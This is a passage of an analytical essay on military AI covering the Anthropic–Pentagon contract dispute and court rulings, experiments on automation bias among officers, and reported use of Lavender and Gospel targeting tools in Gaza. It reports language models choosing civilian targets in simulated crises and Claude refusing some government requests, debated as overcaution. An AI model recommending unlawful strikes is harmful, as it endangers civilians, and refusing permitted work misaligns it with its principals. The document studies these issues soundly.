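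On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by five o'clock on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

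Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

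### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 act on supply-chain security. It refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works.

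Challenges under section 4713 can be brought only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war.

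Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She read section 3252 as applying to covert sabotage, not to open disputes over contract terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, and in his four-page memorandum Michael tied that loss largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

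Four weeks later, on 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also held that it is the president and the secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

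Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she read the 2018 act narrowly. In her view, it deals with suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

Differences in the wording of the two laws explain much of the difference between the courts. Anthropic fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" gives the government more room than "otherwise subvert". The courts were also reviewing different actions. Besides the designation, Lin was reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis. The appeals court was considering only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's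 own supply chain.

But the two courts also disagreed on free speech and fair procedure, where the wording of the two laws matters less. Lin thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic criticised it in public. The majority in Washington thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin also saw no emergency that excused acting before hearing from the company, while the majority found that prompt notice and a later opportunity to respond were enough.

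Lin stressed that nobody at Anthropic can alter or shut down a delivered model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before use. Katsas was more concerned with restrictions already in the model when it arrives. Both can be right, because a model that Anthropic cannot alter after delivery may still refuse a request. The government's main example in the California case was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude declined some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The example shows that refusals happen, but it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

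On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might count as a risk.

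Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have published a decision on the petition by early December. The section 4713 designation therefore remains in force and bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in the military work it covers. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and the wider bans.

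### What Anthropic did not refuse

Neither of the excluded uses was decision support. The appeals court's example of autonomous warfare is a system that picks out a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches a weapon by itself. A version of Claude that proposed the bakery as a target and left the colonel to approve the strike would have complied with both Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*, a critical commentary, describes Claude as integral to the Pentagon's efforts "from Venezuela to Iran", so the military was reportedly using it during the Iran war while the two sides disputed other uses.

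We can therefore learn little from the dispute about how much a person must understand before approving a recommendation. The colonel could have signed after twenty seconds under either contract. A limit on autonomous weapons might even encourage such hasty approval, because an army can comply by adding a person who approves everything. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it couldn't have known whether that person was reviewing recommendations carefully.

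Other suppliers were more accommodating, although their terms are harder to establish. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put the language model Grok on classified and unclassified networks. If officials met Hegseth's July deadline, every contract for AI services should now contain the "any lawful use" clause. Suppliers could still add their own safeguards, but presumably only ones that don't block a lawful use or that the Pentagon has accepted.

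### Who judges what is lawful?

Critics of the "any lawful use" position point out that the user decides what is lawful, so in practice the phrase can come to mean any use that the government's own lawyers approve. A legal adviser who approves a strike on a bakery works for the army that wants to bomb it, and the file is secret. The bakers' families will probably never see the reasoning, let alone challenge it in court.

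Supporters can reply that this is true of every weapon, and that a company would be a worse judge because it sees less of the evidence, answers to its owners, and can change its terms at will. Governments have inspectors, legislative committees with access to secrets, and courts. This reply is convincing against letting suppliers approve individual strikes, and it explains why the alleged demand for a phone call alarmed the Pentagon so much. It is less convincing against a general limit that both sides agree in advance, because writing one doesn't require access to target files.

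The dispute also shows that a department can be badly wrong about its own powers. Hegseth announced a boycott that his lawyers later couldn't defend, and his notices to Congress left out the discussion of milder measures that section 3252 requires. A judge corrected him because the orders were public and a wealthy company could sue, but a mistaken reading of the law in a target file is much less likely to reach a judge.

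A second objection is that the law may lag behind the technology. Amodei raised this objection about surveillance, where software can combine scattered data on millions of people in ways that legislators never considered. The law on targeting has a similar gap concerning the total harm of a faster campaign. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* answers that worries about surveillance should be raised in Congress, not in a contract dispute. The Berkman Klein Center's *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026), which reports Alan Raul's views, also looks to national policy for a solution, though Raul sides with Anthropic on the ban.

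They agree that Congress should act, but until it settles the matter, some default has to apply. The Pentagon's default is to permit any lawful use. The democratic argument supports that default well when legislators have considered a practice and allowed it, but if they wrote the law before the practice was possible, their silence doesn't show that they chose to permit it. A company that refuses has no democratic authority either, but it doesn't need any as long as it is only declining to sell.

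Thayer and Lin both accept that a company may decline to sell, and Lin adds that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, says the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. A government can insist on "any lawful use" in its contracts without declaring a reluctant supplier a security risk. The final court decision will therefore settle how far the government may penalise a supplier, but not whether the contract term is wise.

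Amodei's reason for excluding autonomous weapons is easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's view than his reason for restricting surveillance. He told Michael that his proposals came from knowing how Claude behaves and fails, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. A crane manufacturer sets load limits on the same basis. If the maker warns that a model isn't reliable enough for a task, and no test has shown otherwise, a commander who used it for that task would arguably fall short of the legal standard Sari and Evans describe. In that case, the "any lawful use" clause wouldn't permit the use Anthropic had excluded.

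The two sides would still disagree about who decides when the model is good enough. The Pentagon has a fair claim to that decision, since it can test the model on secret scenarios that the company will never see, and may find the company too cautious. But that claim depends on the quality of the tests. A rule that new models should reach the forces within 30 days and a board that can waive testing requirements make it harder to gather the evidence that would justify overruling the company.

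The government has since found a narrower remedy for the danger of a supplier interfering in mid-operation. Constantin reports that the presidential memorandum of June requires vendors to get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that forces depend on. The rule applies to all vendors, regardless of what they have said in the press. It wouldn't remove refusals already in a model on delivery, so the Pentagon would still have to find those by testing and have a backup for the tasks the model refuses.

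Limits imposed by a single supplier haven't restrained the Pentagon much. Its chief technology officer said that by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Anthropic kept Claude out of the two uses it objected to, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from asking a competitor to support them.

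## Do people still judge for themselves when a machine advises them?

The colonel could trust the program too much or too little. The colonel might sign because the screen shows 0.91 (automation bias), or ignore a correct warning about the bakers because it came from a program (algorithm aversion). Critics mostly worry about automation bias. Dorsey and Bo, for example, argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can all distort human oversight. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars assert this without evidence so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true.

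Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. If the building turned out to be only a bakery, approving the strike because of the score would be an error of commission. Failing to ask about night workers because the file lists no expected civilian deaths would be an error of omission. Most of the military evidence concerns errors of commission.

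### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The most direct evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to join an experiment, and 236 completed it for a tiny bonus to their marks. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

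Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds each. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

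The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the picture against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the young civilians did so in 9.0 per cent.

The paper's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, gives higher figures of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. This is mainly because it counts only the trials in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 per cent of all 516 trials but nearly 8 per cent of the roughly 258 in which the AI was wrong. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI accounts for most of the small remaining difference. The higher figures are more useful for thinking about the colonel because they show how often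 people follow a machine when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they count a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant didn't switch answers. This apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, because the totals match the number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed, and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

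This could account for most of the 44 per cent. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of their practice rounds. At that rate, they would have had no reason to change their answer in about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections. They probably did somewhat worse when timed, so the true number may be lower, but we can't tell from the published figure how often cadets refuse good advice that they need. Kahn and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

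### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were certainly more sceptical, since more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

They were also much better at the task. The public scored only 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. But the gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. Neither knowledge of AI nor experience with it had a significant effect, which weakens the idea that teaching officers about AI is what protects them. The difference could come from military training more generally, from the kind of person who enters West Point, or from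 the three years between the surveys, during which many people became familiar with chatbots.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing tests. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Officers should pay attention to testing, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were responding to a label. In a headquarters, the same habit would protect civilians only if the label were true.

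The task is also much simpler than the colonel's. Questions about aircraft shapes have a right answer, nobody dies if the participant gets one wrong, and seven seconds is a short time but doesn't recreate the stress of combat. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't reliably check the advice. Kahn and colleagues sensibly left these rounds out of the main comparison, because following bad advice there might not be a failure of judgement. But the bakery file is much more like these rounds than the others, because the colonel can't see who is upstairs.

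The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no recommendation. Participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers, so this error could not occur. We therefore cannot infer from the low figures for cadets whether an officer would think of the night shift when the casualty estimate leaves it out.

### A little knowledge, and what officers say they trust

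The civilian answers came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger study of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Earlier experiments had mostly used small American samples and rarely involved military tasks. As Horowitz and Kahn had predicted, the results followed a curve. People with the least exposure to AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, the beginners in the middle were overconfident, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most exposure.

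Few experts can have contributed to the upper end of that curve, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the study's questions about how AI works. At West Point, 33 of the 236 cadets did. The West Point study's regression doesn't reproduce the curve, but it tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed one that rises and then flattens.

Higher-ranking officers say their trust depends on what a system does. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. The officers read about a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology, then rated their trust in the technology. The survey randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, independence from human control and effect on civilians.

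On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of casualties. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1, but a rival such as China having the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, a standard the bakery program would fall far short of.

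The surveyed officers never had to accept or reject a recommendation. A person can report moderate trust in AI on a questionnaire and still approve forty files in ten minutes when the system makes approval easy and time is short. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The survey is better evidence of what officers would want to know about a system than of how they would use one.

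### Decisions to shoot or strike

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in real military targeting. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to *AI for Military Support* by the security technologist Schneier (2026). In the design described in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target, which comes from either an AI system or human analysts.

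Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when they received more detail about the intelligence. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine simply because it is a machine, but it doesn't show that they would catch its mistakes. A difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, and an officer could prefer human analysts while still approving most of the program's bad nominations. Preferring human analysts isn't always a mistake either, because officers should approve fewer of the program's nominations if those are less reliable than the analysts'.

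The researchers found that explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But a tidy list of details, such as an antenna, radio traffic and night-time motorcycles, might also make a bad nomination more convincing. Kahn and colleagues mention research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

In a much smaller Australian experiment in 2024, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets film clips of about 20 seconds. The cadets controlled a crosshair with a mouse and had to protect a reconnaissance team, shooting only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips a stranger carried a gun or rifle, and in others a phone or camera. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like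 those of object-recognition software, and others had no labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong, even though the cadets made many mistakes that accurate labels could have helped them avoid. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that, in the clearer footage of one scene, they decided correctly more than nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle but only about three times in ten when he had a camera, because most of them shot him.

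The experimenters had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an AI tool will save civilians just by putting accurate information on the screen.

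Participants in another study deferred to a machine much more readily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a simulated task, designed to make them feel uncertain, in which they had to tell enemy combatants from civilians. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. They found a more humanlike robot slightly more trustworthy, but it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

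Uncertainty may explain part of the contrast with the Australian cadets, who had a film of the scene and relied on what they saw. If so, the colonel is in the more dangerous position, because officers at a headquarters seldom see a target directly and much of what they know about it has passed through software.

### Advice on whose lives to risk

In all of these tasks, participants judged facts or decided whether to use force. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied whether advice can change a judgement about values. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that helped gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanlike robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

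The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose from five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million). After they had chosen, the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answers. The share was almost the same among cadets advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the human (10 of 21).

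The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers. This is hard to call automation bias, because there is no agreed correct trade between soldiers and civilians to test answers against, and because cadets followed a human adviser just as often. But it suggests that one written recommendation can shift many officers' judgements on such questions, which gives some support to Woodcock's worry about how software arranges choices.

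Every cadet received advice, though, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. They also had little reason to defend their first answers, since the deaths were imaginary and ran into millions. Equal influence in the experiment also wouldn't mean equal influence in an army, because a human adviser with a poor sense of proportion affects one headquarters, while a single program could give the same slanted advice to all of them.

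### What changes in an operations room

The cadets at West Point and in the robot study gave their own answers before they received any advice. At a headquarters the advice usually comes first, because the colonel learns of the building from the nomination. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be less likely to adopt the machine's, so the West Point figures might have been higher if the score had been on the screen from the start. An army could likewise ask staff to assess the raw evidence first, but they would have time for far fewer targets.

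Experience with the system could also change the result. The West Point participants had only ten timed rounds, and their adviser was wrong about half the time when it gave advice. A real system might be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Lushenko cites research suggesting that experience can instead reduce trust, which starts high and falls as users see errors. But targeting staff may never learn that a building they destroyed as a command post was a bakery, in which case the error wouldn't reduce their trust.

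Small error rates also matter when there are many targets. Suppose a validation board reviewed the bakery program's 199 wrong nominations. If it accepted them as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, it would approve about 16. At the public's rate, it would approve about 36. The real number could be higher, because evidence about a building is harder to check than the shape of a wing, or lower, because a board has several members and more than ten seconds to decide.

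Groups may behave differently from individuals. A lawyer might question a score that an intelligence officer has accepted, or might assume that the intelligence staff have already checked it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, and armed forces already have places to run them. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes four days of simulated battle at Nellis, in which software developed under the Maven Smart System gave real-time recommendations to teams handling dynamic targets. The aims included speeding up decisions and reducing mental strain. Such an exercise could also test judgement if the organisers planted wrong target nominations, left some real dangers to civilians out of the files, and counted how many mistakes reached the commander.

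Even that would only be a simulation, and participants who know researchers are watching may take more care than they would months into a real campaign. Evidence from actual wars avoids this problem but seldom includes a comparison group or a reliable record of which recommendations were wrong.

### Does the advice itself respect the law?

How much it matters that people follow a machine's advice depends on what the machine recommends. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models represented nations and chose actions over several turns as each crisis developed.

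The benchmark has four measures. The civilian target rate covers attacks on civilian objects, which the rule of distinction forbids. The dual-use target rate covers attacks on objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as some bridges and power stations. The other two are the average and highest "simulated non-combatant casualty value", which measure how much civilian harm a model accepts in the strikes it chooses. They are based on the casualty values in military doctrine that also led to the Pentagon's former cut-off.

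All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates of between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4. Gemini-2.5 chose an average of 0.90, with an average casualty value of 17.6. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The choice of civilian targets is the clearest failure, because a civilian object doesn't become a lawful target when a war is going badly. The other measures are harder to interpret. An attack on a dual-use object can be lawful, and a casualty value doesn't include the military advantage. Strikes late in a crisis might bring a greater advantage and so justify more harm. The model might also tolerate more harm after repeated violence, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the casualty values alone.

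Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and doesn't claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. Those models might have extra training or a filter that removes protected objects before the model can choose them. A no-strike database could stop a model from recommending a known hospital, but not an unlisted building such as the bakery.

The models are also old by the standards of December 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current systems. Newer models are far more capable, but a model can state the rule of distinction correctly and still rank an unlawful target highly when its instructions reward winning. Anyone buying a newer model could test it on the same scenarios. The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is a strong reason to do so because, as Drinkall argues, choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If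 the Pentagon adopts new models within 30 days of release, that level could change several times a year while the rules officers follow stay the same.

In these simulations, no officer reviewed the model's decisions before a strike. In a headquarters an officer does, and the experiments on people suggest that this officer would stop some unlawful recommendations and miss others. To find out how many, an army would have to give its own officers the model's actual recommendations, including the unlawful ones, in the order and at the pace they would arrive in war.

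## Did the checks hold? Gaza and Ukraine

Nobody outside an army has that record for a real war. The closest substitute is testimony from Gaza, where the reported problem was more that superiors told officers to act on a machine's output than that officers trusted it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with targeting software during the war. They said that in the autumn of 2023 the army let them adopt the software's lists of suspected militants with almost no checking. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this account, and Wolf, who uses it as an illustration, warns that its factual basis is debated.

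### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes the directorate that uses it, where hundreds of soldiers and analysts build a bank of targets before a war so that the air force doesn't run out. A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, reprinted in the NZ Herald, draws on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi as saying that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

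According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Signs that could raise a score, according to Dwoskin, included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing address or phone number.

"Where's Daddy?" tracked people already on a list and alerted an officer when one seemed to have gone home, so the air force could bomb the house. One officer told Abraham about a target who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the bombs fell at three in the morning, the man had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families were in the building.

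In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by the Guardian, the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it is not a list of people whom officers may attack. It denies using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to weigh civilian harm for each strike. The IDF (2024) later presented these tools as ordinary big data processing that makes operations more precise.

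The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture an Israeli colonel gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage that Abraham obtained, the colonel describes a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He says his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and he also insists that people make the decisions.

The rest of the IDF's reply is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, as Elliott (2024) tried to do within weeks in *Expedient or Reckless?* The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. But the officers also say that the army authorised the shortcuts, and the IDF's answer is incompatible with that claim.

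### The figures and who gave them

Four of the six officers said Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this was the peak, because the total rose and fell with the threshold. The IDF denies that such a kill list exists.

The 10 per cent error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent correct. The officers say the army then approved wholesale use of the lists.

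B. also said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day, and confirmed only that the target was a man, since the army believed that the two groups had no women in their military wings. That check could not catch the mistake he described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

One officer put the limit on civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant at 15, and another put it at 20. The army had on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. B. remembered the limit for junior militants dropping to five after the first week and then rising again. Dwoskin reports a similar figure, about 15, from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told her that in 2014 the accepted figure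 was one civilian for a high-level target.

The testimony is inconsistent in places. The army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Either someone has the dates wrong, or officers relied on Lavender's lists before they had permission, or Lavender guided less of the early bombing than the article suggests.

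### Seconds, minutes or hours?

According to Dwoskin, vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite her work when they call early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

Her investigation supports them less firmly than that. It also reports that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. One person repeated B.'s account that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The same person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

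A range from three minutes to five hours also gives little indication of how long a check usually took. The target centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had vetted names for eight hours a day, they could have covered 37,000 names in less than a day at three minutes each, but would have needed 77 days at five hours each. They could therefore have checked only part of the list thoroughly in the first weeks. But the army may never have meant to strike everyone on it, and analysts could have reserved their time for the people it did intend to strike.

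The checks probably varied by unit, week and the target's rank, and some were probably as minimal as B. described. The two investigations may share sources, so their agreement on the male-only check is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations. Still, an account that critics of the "20 seconds" story cite in their favour describes the army relaxing its own rule at the start of the war and sometimes ignoring what remained of it.

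### Ten per cent of 37,000

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender flagged 3,700 people by mistake. That is only about one in 600 of Gaza's residents, so the program could classify almost everyone correctly and still put thousands of the wrong people on a list.

The figure is less reliable than it looks. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 13 per cent because of sampling error alone, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 people. The result also applies only to the threshold used that day. Suppose a list of 20,000 names was 90 per cent correct, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 weaker matches, of which 70 per cent were correct. The full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19 per cent. Finally, the result depends on what staff counted as a correct match. Abraham reports that they checked for affiliation with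 Hamas, which ran Gaza's government, so they might have counted a police officer who was not a fighter as correct.

The number of unlawful strikes could be lower or higher than 3,700. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people on the list the air force attacked. A mistaken strike can also be lawful if the commander took every feasible precaution, while a disproportionate strike is unlawful even if the target was a real militant.

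The error rate matters more as evidence of what the army knew. Sari and Evans would let commanders rely on a system with proven reliability, and the sample was at least an attempt to prove it. But the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a known error rate of one in ten is a reason to doubt every name. Spending a few seconds checking the target's sex seems unlikely to have removed that doubt, particularly when the target was asleep at home and the army had chosen when to strike. After officers lowered the threshold, they had no test of the list they were using.

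### The software, the threshold and the permissions

In explaining civilian deaths in Gaza, IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, separates flawed data and model bias from a low threshold for targeting and a high tolerance for civilian casualties. Public argument often groups these problems together as "the AI", but better software would fix only some of them.

The software also had faults. A person who worked with Lavender's data scientists said its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, which made it more likely to flag people who communicated as civilians do. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. The estimates of civilian harm were crude too. One program reduced a house's pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that was thought to have left. If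 half had left, a house of ten counted as five people, even if several displaced families were sheltering there. Dwoskin describes another program that counted phones connected to a nearby tower, and so missed small children and anyone whose phone battery was dead. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli tools, including one that monitored evacuation with phone data, and also criticised their faulty data and inexact approximations.

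People set the score at which someone could be killed, and by B.'s account they changed it to meet demand. On days when targets ran out, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. With a broad enough definition of a Hamas operative, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. A perfect scoring program would not have prevented that, because people would still have chosen the threshold.

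Commanders also had permission to kill a certain number of bystanders in each strike, and this may have mattered most. In a hundred strikes on junior militants in their homes, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean that ten of the targets were the wrong men. A limit of 15 bystanders per strike would allow up to 1,500 other deaths, even if every one of Lavender's mistakes were corrected. The actual number could be far lower, but nobody knows, because the officers said that the army stopped assessing strikes on junior targets to save time. That decision also removed the best way to find out whether the error rate was still 10 per cent.

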